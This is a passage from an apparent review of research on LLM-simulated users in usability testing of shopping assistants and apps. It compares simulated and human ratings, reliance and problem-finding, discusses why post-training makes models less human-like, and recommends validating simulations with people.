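Models may also tend to give mildly positive ratings whatever the product. The Rufus twins averaged 3.97 out of 5, and the simulated office workers with no information nearly always chose 6 out of 7. With this tendency, models would rate products that people love too low and products that people merely tolerate too high. That would fit the Rufus result, where people averaged 4.5, but not the exaggerated difference that Meshi and colleagues found.

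Wang and Siu suggest learning a correction from human data, which could stretch the simulated ratings as well as shift them. In its simplest form:

corrected rating = a + b × simulated rating

Estimating a and b requires human ratings of at least two products, and preferably many more. The simulated ratings must also differ between products when the human ratings do. If simulated users give both a good and a mediocre assistant a 4, the two adjusted ratings will be the same whatever the values of a and b.

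### Saying that you trust an assistant and relying on it

Most of these studies treat trust as an opinion, which participants express in a rating or a comment. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behavior such as following an assistant's advice or changing its output. For example, a shopper can rate their trust in Rufus 3 out of 5 and still buy the first monitor it recommends.

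*From Prompts to Users* (Jirásková, 2026), a master's thesis that reviews the field, counts trust among the topics for which simulated users are least suitable, arguing that a language model can comment on trust without being exposed to any risk. This is a good reason not to treat a model's statement of trust as a report of an experience, but it doesn't show that the model will predict people's ratings badly. Many human ratings also come from people with little at stake, including those in the Rufus study, where nobody paid for anything.

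Reliance is easier to check, because an assistant's advice can be right or wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect answers from an AI and underreliance as rejecting correct ones. It cites an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where the tool was often wrong.

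*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports figures that a simulated user would have to reproduce. In one experiment, people's reliance on a language model's advice was 83% on the first trial. It fell when they learned the correct answers and could see how reliable the model was, but it reached about the level of chance, 21%, only when they were very confident in their own answer and had learned that the model was consistently unhelpful. They followed advice from a language model that was helpful only some of the time more often than advice from helpful people.

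Ratings alone can't reveal whether simulated users behave this way. In this made-up example, an assistant gives ten correct and ten incorrect recommendations to each group:

| | Trust rating | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Simulated users | 4.0 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The trust ratings match perfectly, but a company that tested only with the simulated users would greatly underestimate how many customers its assistant misleads.

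Neither the Rufus study nor the Walmart study measured reliance in this way. In the Rufus study, trust ratings did not differ significantly, but the logs show that the twins opened more of the recommended products. This hints that ratings can miss differences in behavior, though the pop-ups may explain the result. Since the shopping tasks had no correct answer, the logs can't show who relied on Rufus too much.

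*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) tests simulated users directly by putting them through a reliance experiment that people have already done. It uses REL-A.I., a method for measuring how much people rely on language models. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) instead examines whether models rely on imperfect partners to the right degree. A model that did so perfectly would be a poor simulated user, because it would catch mistakes that people miss.

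## The usability problems that simulated users find

Simulated users that gave inaccurate ratings would still be useful if they found the same usability problems as people. To check this, researchers have to compare two lists of problems, which is harder than comparing two average ratings.

### Matching two lists

Real and simulated users can describe the same problem in different words, so researchers need a rule for deciding when two reports match. For example, a shopper might complain that Rufus shows "hardly any monitors", while a simulated user reports that "the chat makes it hard to compare options". In *Grounding Persona-Driven Usability Simulation in Established Standards*, Touir, Ktata and Soui count two reports as a match when both point to the same part of the screen or stretch of interaction and cite the same family of design guidelines. A looser rule would produce more matches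 and a better score even if the simulated users reported the same problems.

The score also depends on the reference list, the set of problems that researchers treat as real. In a made-up example, people find eight problems with a shopping assistant, simulated users report ten, and four are on both lists. Experts then check the six that only the simulated users reported and decide that three are real.

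| Reference list | Simulated users found | People found | Simulated users' false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's list | 4 of 8 (50%) | 8 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Combined list, after the check | 7 of 11 (64%) | 8 of 11 (73%) | 3 of 10 |

Both rows describe the same sessions. If the reference list contains only the problems that people found, any real problem that only the simulated users found counts as a false alarm. Adding these problems to the list raises the simulated users' score and lowers people's. A team can avoid this by planting known problems in a test product, but then it learns only about the kinds of problem it thought to plant.

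### Forty-eight people and a smartwatch

SimUser, a 2024 tool, uses one language model to play the user and another to play the app. Its developers compared its feedback with comments from 24 students and 24 older adults (average age about 61). Each person recorded a run on two versions of a simple Apple Watch fitness app, then went back through the screens with an experimenter, who collected their comments. SimUser, running on GPT-4, produced ten rounds of feedback for each group and version.

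SimUser covered 80% of people's 2,875 comments, with results from 35.7% to 100% depending on the group, the version and the type of comment. But nearly half of the comments only described how people read the screen or what they pressed. SimUser covered 93% of these. For comments about usability itself, the published counts give 68%:

| Comments about | Older adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Information and functions | 71% | 66% |
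| Layout | 85% | 66% |
| Sounds, vibrations and other feedback | 73% | 49% |
| Ways of operating the watch | 80% | 39% |
| Navigation | 96% | 79% |
| All five | 79% | 58% |

Students often suggested newer ways of operating the watch, such as custom gestures, but SimUser rarely did. Some participants compared the app with other running apps, while SimUser had no experience with any. SimUser also favored feedback by sound and vibration, but eight students said sound was highly undesirable in public.

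The percentages count comments rather than distinct problems, so a complaint made by 20 people counts 20 times as much as one made by a single person. SimUser's developers also left false alarms out of the calculation, although about 45% of its feedback matched nothing that people had said. Some of this unmatched feedback may be valuable. For example, a simulated older runner with high blood pressure wanted a way to get emergency help, which none of the 24 older participants mentioned. But the developers warn that so much extra feedback could make the useful parts hard to find.

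Twenty-one designers who were shown SimUser gave it a System Usability Scale score of 66, close to average, and found its long text output hard to digest. They judged whether the tool was pleasant to use and inspiring, so their answers don't show whether its findings were correct. GPT-4 is several generations old, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a current model.

### Inspecting screens instead of using the product

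In a heuristic evaluation, a specialist checks an interface against a list of design principles and notes every violation. One principle is that users should always be able to see what the system is doing. Participants in a usability test, unlike the specialist, are trying to get something done. They may never notice an inconsistent font, but may get stuck on a page that looks fine to a specialist.

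Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, had GPT-4 inspect screenshots of an apartment rental app and a language-learning app. Five experienced freelancers also inspected each app. The reference list of usability problems included everything that GPT-4, the freelancers and five trained research assistants reported, except items that the researchers judged not to be problems.

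| | GPT-4 | Five experts combined |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the rental app | 97 of 133 (73%) | 76 of 133 (57%) |
| Problems in the language app | 87 of 113 (77%) | 71 of 113 (63%) |
| Problems of layout and clutter, both apps | 32 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Problems that span several screens, both apps | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Catastrophic problems, both apps | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| False alarms, both apps | 95 | 9 |

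A single expert found only 17% or 18% of the problems on average. GPT-4's lead over the five experts combined is less impressive than it looks, because the reference list is made up of problems that GPT-4 and the experts reported, which favors whoever reports more. GPT-4's prompt required at least two problems for each of ten principles in each of four tasks, or at least 80 reports per app. The sample instructions for the experts contain no quota.

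The paper's totals give a minimum for the share of the experts' problems that GPT-4 also found, though the paper doesn't report the share itself. In the rental app, GPT-4 found 97 problems and the experts found 76, all from a list of 133, so they share at least 97 + 76 − 133 = 40. GPT-4 therefore found at least 53% of the problems the experts found. The same calculation gives at least 63% for the language app.

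About a third of GPT-4's reports were false alarms, compared with 6% of the experts'. It flagged the phone's own Wi-Fi icon as if it were part of the app, and a button that was prominent because people needed it. Of the 37 additional real problems it found across the two apps, 25 were cosmetic. It often missed inconsistencies between screens, such as the language app's use of "courses", "collections", "lessons" and "sessions" without a clear distinction. Baymard, a commercial usability research firm, puts the accuracy of most generative AI tools for such reviews at 50% to 75%, up from 20% for ChatGPT 4.0 two years earlier.

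Using a product can reveal problems that don't show in screenshots. In one checkout process that Touir and colleagues tested, the main button moved after the form was validated. A review of the static screens had missed the problem, but simulated users went back and forth looking for the next step.

Touir and colleagues ran simulated users on 45 interface prototypes and compared their reports with problems labeled by three experts per prototype. Before a report counted, a second model checked whether the screen element existed, the session made sense and the simulated user had stayed in character. With one set of guidelines, this check raised the share of reports that matched an expert's from 75% to 91%, while the share of the experts' problems that the simulated users found fell slightly, from 88% to 85%. Contradictions of the persona, such as acknowledging a limitation and then acting as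 if it didn't exist, fell from 45% to 0.8%.

These results are good, but the reference list of problems again comes from expert inspection. The results therefore show that simulated users can report what experts would object to, which may differ from what would trouble an ordinary customer.

### What researchers made of UXAgent's sessions

Another approach is to ask professionals whether simulated sessions are useful. In *UXAgent*, five usability researchers with one to six years' experience each spent about 40 minutes on the records of 60 simulated jacket shoppers. They were asked to treat the shopping study as their own and look for ways to improve it before recruiting human participants.

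The researchers said the behavior was "not like real humans", mainly because the simulated shoppers' recorded thoughts were so detailed. They gave realism an average of 3 out of 5 and helpfulness 3.4, though the paper calls the data "very helpful". They gave much higher scores to the summary of outcomes (4.6) and the chat in which they could interview a simulated shopper (4.8).

A pilot study can expose flaws in the plan even if its participants aren't perfectly realistic. One researcher noticed that the study recorded how many actions shoppers took but not what kind, a problem better caught before running 60 paid sessions. Another saw that non-binary personas bought less often and suspected that the shop had few unisex products. In the log, one of them searched for a "unisex jacket", opened a women's jacket and left without buying anything. The paper says this proved the hypothesis, but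 one session can only suggest it. A quick check of the shop's catalog would confirm or refute it.

The researchers worried that the model was reproducing stereotypes, such as women buying more than men, and that these biases would distort the design of the real study. They also made mistakes when analyzing the data. One began comparing shoppers named Jake with the others, although the names were random. Another sorted one spreadsheet column without the others, which scrambled the rows and led to wrong conclusions.

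The study doesn't show how many of the problems were real, since no people did the same task. The high rating for the interviews deserves particular caution, because a simulated shopper's fluent explanations are pleasant to read but hard to check.

Another complaint was the volume of text, which newer tools are designed to reduce. *UXCascade* (Holter, Koh and colleagues, 2026) groups simulated users' feedback by persona, goal and outcome, and links the users' reasoning to specific problems.

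### Whether a handful of simulated users is enough

In 1993, Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer proposed a formula for the share of usability problems that n participants find between them:

share found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one participant finds a share p of the problems on average, each participant misses a given problem with probability 1 − p, and n independent participants all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.31, five participants find 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, of the problems. The common advice to test with five people comes from this calculation.

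Sharma and colleagues argue that the formula "extends naturally to AI personas", and suggest that a small, carefully selected set of personas can approximate the diversity of roughly 100 real users. Their Walmart study can't confirm this because it doesn't report how many problems each persona found, so p is unknown.

The formula also assumes that participants are independent. People differ in eyesight, patience and experience, so a problem that one person misses may well trip up the next. Personas that run on the same model share its blind spots. Suppose a product has 100 problems and the model can detect only 40 of them, each with a probability of 77.5% per run. One run then finds 31 problems on average, so p is 0.31 as before, but further runs add very little:

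| Runs or participants | Formula | One model with blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 52% | 38% |
| 5 | 84% | 40% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 40% |

A team that looked only at the simulated results would stop seeing new problems after a few runs and might conclude that it had found nearly all of them.

In a rough test against the figures from Zhong and colleagues, the formula works well for the human experts. If one expert finds 18% of the rental app's problems, the formula predicts that five will find 63%, and the five experts found 57%. For the language app, it predicts 61%, and the experts found 63%.

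The assumption that repeat runs are independent fails for GPT-4. One run found 73% of the rental app's problems, so an independent second run should find about 73% of the first run's list again and bring the total to 93%. Zhong and colleagues report that repeat runs found about 94% of the earlier issues again, which means a second run would have raised the total only to about 75%. The 94% is uncertain because they calculated it from 182 issues, while GPT-4's original list had only 140. But they also report that repeat runs differed mainly in wording, which suggests that the runs found mostly the same problems.

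These runs all used the same prompt without personas, and varied personas might make the results less alike. SimUser did use personas, but in a trial, five rounds still covered over 90% of what ten rounds produced. In the main study, ten rounds per version missed 42% of the students' comments about usability, and another ten would probably have repeated much of the same feedback.

Switching to another company's model may not help much. When Zhong and colleagues ran the same inspection with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models added 43 false alarms to the combined list and no real problems. There may have been little left to find, since the list already included problems found by ten people per app, but both models also found far fewer of the known problems than GPT-4 did.

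### Ordinary interfaces and AI assistants

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary interfaces, including a watch app, two phone apps, a web shop and a set of prototypes. Walmart's button uses AI, but participants judged it from a design prototype. Only the Rufus study had people and simulated users work with a live AI assistant. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two groups gave similar design feedback, but their study didn't match individual problems between the groups. Several complaints came almost entirely from people.

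An assistant's mistakes vary from session to session, and users can report only the ones that occur in their own sessions. Suppose an assistant ignores the shopper's budget in 10% of sessions, and users notice half the time. Then p, the chance that a single session reveals the problem, is 0.05. Five sessions have a 23% chance of revealing it, compared with 95% for 60 sessions.

Simulated users have an advantage here because it is easy to run 60 sessions with them, and the assistant's mistakes vary between runs even if the simulated users behave the same way, so more sessions can reveal more mistakes. But the simulated users have to recognize a mistake when it happens. If the model playing the shopper always accepts a $419 monitor on a $400 budget, the probability p that a session reveals the problem is zero, and even a thousand sessions will produce no complaint about it.

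## Why counts and outcomes are reproduced better than feelings and choices

A simulated shopper that accepts a $419 monitor on a $400 budget might do so because its training made it agreeable, because the extra $19 isn't its own money, or because it never registered the price. Each cause would need a different remedy. These and three other explanations, several of which could be true at once, could also account for why simulated users match people on purchases and message counts more often than on product choices and feelings.

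### The task fixes the result

Sun and colleagues' instructions for Rufus almost required a purchase and at least one message. If this is why people and twins matched on both, they should no longer match without that instruction.

Tang and colleagues' study offers a rough check. It compared simulated shoppers with 5,274 recorded sessions from a large East Asian marketplace, where customers came for their own reasons. The customers' conversion rate was 13.5%, while the rates for four simulated shoppers that had only a prompt were 1.6%, 4.5%, 31.0% and 64.3%. But these simulated shoppers also differed in design from the Rufus twins, so the missing instruction may not be the only cause.

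A cleaner experiment would keep the shop, the model and the personas the same and vary only the instruction. One group of people and simulated users would be told to put a monitor in the cart, a second to do so only if they liked one, and a third just to look around. If the gap between human and simulated purchases widened from group to group, the instruction would have produced the original match. If simulated purchases fell about as much as human purchases, the simulated users would have captured something about why people buy.

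This explanation covers only the matches. It doesn't say why the twins rated their purchases lower than people did.

### An assigned goal costs nothing

A real customer can waste money or time, get bored, or regret a purchase. A simulated user risks none of this, so it should give too little weight to price and keep going when a real person would give up. Chen's simulated parents fit this prediction, since they kept considering a service that real parents dismissed.

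The Rufus study fits this explanation less well, because its human participants had little at stake either. They earned about $9.70 each, based on $15.50 an hour for an average of 37.5 minutes, and nobody had to pay for a monitor. Their simulated twins still behaved differently, so a lack of financial risk can't explain the difference. Time and boredom might, since only the people had to sit through the session.

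Simulated customers can also learn behavior that comes from having something to lose. After training on real service chats, TRACER-7B matched customers' decisions about leaving contact details far more often than prompted models did, even though it had no phone number of its own to protect. The prompted models may therefore have lacked evidence of how much such risks matter to people, and records of real customers can supply it.

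Researchers could use a lottery to test whether simulated users behave differently from people because they have nothing at stake. One group of participants would know that one in ten of them will receive the monitor they choose, plus whatever remains of the $400. A second group would shop hypothetically. Simulated users would get a description of one arrangement or the other. If the lack of stakes explains the difference, simulated users should resemble the hypothetical shoppers more than the lottery group, and hearing about the lottery should change their behavior less than it changes people's.

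### Training to be helpful

Developers first train a chatbot's base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it written by people. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly. An assistant should be patient and thorough, but customers often are neither. If this explanation is right, base models should imitate people better than the assistants made from them.

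Naous and colleagues tested how consistently models stay in the user's role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer about 61% of the time, as if it were the assistant. UserLM-8b, which was trained on people's messages, did so about 6% of the time. In another test, when the assistant suggested a different topic, GPT-4o kept to its original question in 71% of cases and UserLM-8b in 95%.

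The paper's results table doesn't support the stronger claim in its abstract that "better assistants yield worse simulators". GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of six tests and worse on the other three, and a larger and a smaller Llama assistant also split the tests evenly. The claim in the discussion section, that stronger assistants aren't necessarily better simulated users, is more defensible.

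Another experiment in the paper isolates the effect of assistant training more cleanly. Naous and colleagues trained user models on the same human messages, starting either from a base model or from the assistant version of that model. Those that started from a base model predicted people's messages better. The larger model did better than the smaller one when both started from base models, but worse when both started from assistants, with a perplexity of 27.3 against 18.5. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real messages, so lower is better.

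The same effect appears beyond chat. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the probability each model assigned to the response a person gave. Base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for ordinary assistants and 0.14 for reasoning models. But within the Qwen family, the gap for assistants grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models improved.

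Training a model to be an assistant makes it worse at predicting people in some situations and better in others. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base models and assistants on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to believe a seller. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But in single-round games, the assistant was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and assistants also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that assistants predict sensible behavior well, but not what people do after an opponent has disappointed or cheated them. A session with a shopping assistant is closer to the longer games, because a shopper's third message depends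 on the two replies before it.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found another difference, between questions people agree on and questions that divide them. They used 20 collections of survey answers, judgments and choices to test how well models reproduced the spread of answers in a group. Assistant training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the training lowered scores.

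Overall, though, the larger assistants in *SimBench* beat their base models, which seems to contradict the results from the psychology experiments. The difference in method may explain part of this. Hu and colleagues asked assistants to state what percentage of people would choose each option, while Binz and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to each response. An assistant may predict that many customers are rude and still be polite when it plays one. Binz and colleagues' method is closer to a usability test, because a simulated user has to act rather than forecast.

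Assistant training could have this effect even if every example came from a person. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show why. If a model starts out matching the distribution of human replies, standard preference training aims for this new distribution:

trained probability = human probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

The reward is higher for replies that people prefer, β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people answer a question curtly and 40% politely, and reward/β is 1.1 higher for the polite answer. Since exp(1.1) is about 3, the polite answer's weight triples from 0.4 to 1.2, relative to 0.6 for the curt answer, and its probability rises from 40% to 67%. The human distribution would stay unchanged only if all replies had the same reward.

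Yuan and colleagues confirmed this with answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Models trained with more weight on popular answers predicted unseen human answers worse than models trained with equal weight on all answers. Giving more weight to unpopular answers, or assigning the same weights at random, also made predictions worse. The harm therefore came from weighting the answers unequally, regardless of which ones were favored.

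None of these experiments measured users' satisfaction or trust after they used a product. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a base model as an assistant and another on human messages, then have both copies and a group of people use the same shopping assistant. If the first copy were more patient and gave blander ratings than the second, its training as an assistant would be the likely cause. The base model without further training would be a less useful comparison because it might not follow its persona or finish the task.

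### Feelings that leave no trace

If participants' feelings often don't show in the text, both humans and machines will judge those feelings poorly from a transcript. In Meshi and colleagues' data, human and machine readers were about equally poor at identifying how participants had felt, though they agreed with each other. They also agreed 81% of the time on whether a shopper had accepted a recommendation, which is usually clear from the text.

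A digital twin has an even harder task than these readers, because it has to produce its person's rating after a conversation that person never had. This may explain why individual ratings are so hard to match, but it doesn't explain errors in the average. An observer who can't tell which shoppers were annoyed can still learn that 10% of them usually are, and get the overall figure right. The Rufus twins' average satisfaction was too low, so something other than missing information must have lowered their ratings.

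Researchers could measure how much information transcripts leave out by asking different groups of readers to guess participants' ratings. One group would see only the transcript, a second would also see clicks and pauses, and a third would also hear the participant thinking aloud. Accuracy should rise with each addition. Participants could also reread their own transcripts a month later and guess the ratings they had given. If they did little better than the other readers, that would suggest the transcripts don't record the feelings behind the ratings.

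### A different view of the product

If UXAgent's simulated shoppers do poorly because they can't see the page, they should do worst where appearance matters, as with clothes or a cramped chat window. They should also improve when given pictures.

Tang and colleagues trained one simulated shopper on text descriptions and another on screenshots, using human sessions for both:

| Measure | Text | Screenshots | Real customers |
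|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the customer's product categories, 0 to 100 | 24.4 | 32.6 | – |
| Hit rate for exact products | 3.9% | 10.5% | – |
| Item page view rate | 7.6% | 32.9% | 29.6% |
| Conversion rate | 7.6% | 4.9% | 13.5% |

With screenshots, simulated shoppers viewed product pages at close to the real rate and made better product choices, though they still missed most of the exact items real shoppers chose. Their conversion rate moved further from the real one. Not seeing the page therefore explains only part of the gap in choices and search.

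A missing picture can't explain GPT-4o's extra politeness in τ-bench, where people and simulated customers both see only chat messages. Waiting is another possible factor, since a person may sit through ten seconds of loading that never appear in a simulated user's input, but these studies didn't vary loading times.

Researchers could also run the test in the other direction, giving some human shoppers the same stripped-down text that UXAgent receives and others the normal page. If only the shoppers with the normal page complained that the chat shows too few options, the text format would be enough to explain why the twins don't.

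### A persona that leaves the choice open

A persona may specify a home office, a $400 budget and an interest in reviews, but dozens of monitors would suit that person. Suppose 40% of people who fit the persona would choose an LG monitor, 30% a Dell and 30% an MSI. A model that always gives the most likely answer would choose the LG every time, while one that chose in proportion to people's preferences would reproduce those shares.

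The first model would match a randomly chosen person 40% of the time, and the second only 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). Researchers who select simulated users by how often they match individuals could therefore end up with a group that varies far too little. The Rufus twins had this problem and made almost twice as many duplicate picks as people did, although their low sampling temperature probably contributed.

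If thin personas are the cause, more relevant detail should help, but the evidence so far is mixed. Binz and colleagues added facts such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results to the prompt, and the effect on predictions of individual responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Some of these facts may not have been relevant, since nationality, for example, may have little to do with how quickly a person recognizes a word in an experiment. On questions chosen because groups answer them differently, Hu and colleagues found that describing a specific group instead of the general population lowered five models' scores by 1 to 5 points. But personas did help a trained model predict how Amazon shoppers' sessions would end.

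Researchers could add detail to the persona in steps, from demographics to past purchases to a shortlist of monitors the person had considered. At each step, they would run the twin many times and ask the person to repeat the task. If the match rate rose toward the rate at which people repeat their own choices, the persona had lacked detail the model needed. If the twin kept choosing the same popular monitor even with the shortlist, the problem would be how the model uses the information.

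### What the task fixes and what it leaves open

The usual summary, that simulated users get structure right and feelings wrong, has too many exceptions. Some counts are far off, and some average ratings agree. Sorting measures by how much the task leaves open works better:

| Measure | Type | Left open by the task? | Simulated users compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases with Rufus | Structural | Hardly | Nearly identical |
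| Messages to Rufus | Structural | A little | No significant difference |
| Clicks with Rufus | Structural | Yes | About half as many |
| Turns in ConvApparel | Structural | Yes | Poor match |
| Assistant's success in τ-bench | Structural | Yes | Up to 14 points higher |
| Willingness to use the τ-bench assistant again | Self-report | Yes | Much higher |
| Trust in Rufus | Self-report | Yes | No significant difference |

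Success in τ-bench may look fixed, because each task has only one correct outcome. But whether the assistant reaches that outcome depends on the conversation. To avoid deciding such cases by intuition, researchers can measure how much people differ. Hu and colleagues use normalized entropy for this:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

k is the number of possible results and pᵢ is the share of people with result i. H is 0 when everyone has the same result and 1 when all results are equally common. All 80 human sessions with Rufus ended in a purchase, so H for that result is 0. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the assistant succeeded with people 63.6% of the time on τ-bench, which gives an H of 0.95, one of the highest for the results in the table.

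Trust in Rufus is an exception to the sorting rule. People could give any rating from 1 to 5, yet their average rating didn't differ significantly from that of the simulated users. But a model that answers 4 out of 5 to nearly everything will sometimes match the human average by chance, so the rule is more reliable for the spread of answers and for matches between individuals than for averages.

Arithmetic also explains part of the rule. When people differ more, any two of them agree less often, so even a perfect simulated user would match fewer individuals. A fair test would take many measures from one study and compare how well simulated users match people with how well people match each other. If the gap between the two grew with H, that would support the rule.

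Even then, the spread among people wouldn't explain everything. In *SimBench*, models reproduced opinions and self-descriptions in surveys better than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. The division into structure and feelings would suggest the opposite, and people disagree about survey questions too. The models' training data may contain more about people's opinions than about their choices between gambles.

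### Whether the gap will shrink

Some of the gap may come from the studies rather than from simulated users in general. Much of the evidence comes from older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, often with simple prompts, and the human data are noisy. Noise may explain some of the mismatches with individuals, since people often don't repeat their own answers. But random noise doesn't push an average in one direction, so it can't explain why GPT-4o was so much more polite than people as a τ-bench customer.

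Better prompts have had mixed results. Telling Chen's simulated parents that they could lose interest removed most of their excess interest on average, but a prompt that described human habits in detail made GPT-5-mini less accurate as a simulated τ-bench customer. Newer models aren't always better either, and the harm from post-training grew across Qwen generations. Hu and colleagues found that larger models reproduced people's answers better but that extra reasoning didn't help, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score falling from 40.8 to 39.5 when it was used.

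Training on human behavior has the best record. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama model trained on psychology experiments, on tasks new to it. Its predictions improved by 0.28 standard deviations, about two and a half times the average loss in ordinary assistants. Yuan and colleagues got more human-like answers by training on human responses than by adding a persona to the prompt, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. On *SimBench*, however, Centaur scored 8.5, while the ordinary assistant version of the same base model scored 16.6. The assistant did better on questions where people mostly agree, though Centaur was better at preserving disagreement.

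If assistant training causes the gap, the gap should shrink as developers train models specifically to act as users. If it comes from what simulated users perceive, screenshots and realistic delays should narrow it. Records of customers who spent their own money could teach a model how people respond to cost, even though the model pays nothing. Tang and colleagues' simulated shopper had both screenshots and training on real sessions, but when people compared its sessions with real ones, they still judged the real session more realistic 74% of the time.

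Two of the explanations give no reason to expect better models to close the gap. If simulated users match real ones on purchases because of an instruction, any model that can follow instructions will produce the match, and it will reveal equally little about all of them. If a feeling isn't expressed in the transcript, a stronger model can't read it there. Better models could partly make up for thin personas. With enough shopping records, a model could learn that 40% of people like Participant 18 choose an LG monitor, but it would need to know more about her to predict whether she will.

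## Using simulated users in early-stage evaluation

A design team can use simulated users despite their errors, as long as it checks the results with people before they affect customers. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this approach "simulate-then-validate". Researchers simulate a study to find flaws in its design and decide which ideas are worth testing, then run the test with people. It is riskier to show that simulated users match people on one product and then rely on simulated users alone for the next. Hullman and colleagues argue that past agreement can't rule out a systematic error in the new setting.

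In a comparison covering 156 published experiments, simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. However, they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where human participants had not. A simulated pilot can therefore easily appear to confirm an idea that makes no difference to real users.

### A pilot without people

Suppose a team at an online store has built a shopping assistant. It has three drafts of the assistant's opening message, eight test tasks, a questionnaire and enough money for 50 human participants. Before recruiting anyone, the team runs each task with ten personas on each of three models, for 240 sessions per draft.

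| Stage | What the simulated result may decide | What it may not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the tasks | Which tasks to repair or drop | How many customers would finish them |
| Checking the log | What to fix in the recording software | How customers will behave |
| Checking the questionnaire | Which questions to reword | What people will answer |
| Looking for breakdowns | Which reproducible faults to fix now | Whether any faults remain |
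| Comparing drafts | Which clearly broken draft to drop | Which of two similar drafts is better |
| Study with people | Nothing by itself, though it may sharpen an average | Choices, trust, satisfaction and giving up |

If all three models fail to find a waterproof jacket under $60, the store may not sell one. The software that operates the browser could also be at fault, so someone has to check the catalog. If a model completes the task, that shows only that the task is possible.

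The safest use of simulated users is to test whether the log records what users do, because this works even if they don't behave like real people. For example, a team can tell ten simulated users to quit after their second message, then check that the log shows ten exits. In the OPeRA study of Amazon shoppers, a check like this would have revealed before the first real shopper arrived that the browser extension didn't record exits.

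*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) examines the reasoning that models write while answering a survey, to check whether simulated people from different demographic groups understand each question as its author intended. The team can use the same method on its questionnaire. For example, some simulated users might take "The assistant was responsive" to be about speed and others about relevance. The team would then reword the statement.

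A sensible answer from a simulated participant is weak evidence that a question works. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 21 researchers rehearsed their interviews on simulated participants. The rehearsals helped them notice gaps and write follow-up questions, but the researchers warned that overly cooperative answers could hide a weak question. A simulated participant may give three thoughtful sentences in reply to a question that a person would shrug at. The researchers' impressions of how much their interview plans had improved also only partly matched the documented changes. A team should therefore still try its questionnaire on two or three people.

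Searching for breakdowns works best for faults that anyone can confirm. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve case studies with companies, using personas from the MatrAIx collection. In one, simulated visitors to an industrial website followed links labeled "try for free" and reached sales forms. A designer can check that in a minute by clicking the link. After fixing a fault, the team can follow Touir and colleagues by sending the same personas through the same task again to confirm that the failure is gone and the repair hasn't broken anything else in the task.

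Other findings need to be tested with human participants. In another of the twelve cases, about 98% of simulated users reached the signup page of a professional network, but only about 1% said they would register. In explaining their answers, they mentioned identity checks and what would happen to their documents. The worry about documents is worth asking human participants about, but the 1% is not a forecast of how many real users would register.

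### Safeguards

Running the same test with several models is an easy way to find results that depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues tested a car assistant with pairs of personas that differed only in whether they volunteered their preferences or waited for the assistant to ask. When the task was to cancel a stop, volunteering raised the share of satisfied preferences by 18 to 44 percentage points with all three models. In a task about a breakfast stop, the effect depended on the model. The team could reasonably test the first result with people, but should distrust the second. Agreement between models is still limited evidence, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

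The team also needs a deliberately poor version of its assistant, such as one that ignores the shopper's budget. Comparing it with the real version, as in the ConvApparel experiment, shows whether simulated users react to bad service at all. If they report as much satisfaction with the poor version as with the real one, then a tie between two drafts is no evidence that the drafts are equally good. Simulated users that pass this test may still miss differences between two serious drafts, which are harder to tell apart.

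The human sessions should cover both easy and hard tasks, because the simulation's error can change with difficulty. In this made-up example, the team would get into trouble by testing people only on easy tasks:

| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| Hard | 45% | 60% | +15 points |

Applying the correction calculated from easy tasks to hard tasks would lower their estimated success rate from 45% to 40%, further from the true 60%. To avoid this, the team gives every participant one easy and one hard task. It sorts tasks into easy and hard using one batch of simulated runs, then measures success in a fresh batch to guard against regression to the mean.

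The report should give behavior, outcomes and ratings separately. In a single score, an overly high completion rate could offset an overly low satisfaction rating, even though the two errors need different responses. A single score also wouldn't show which results people have checked.

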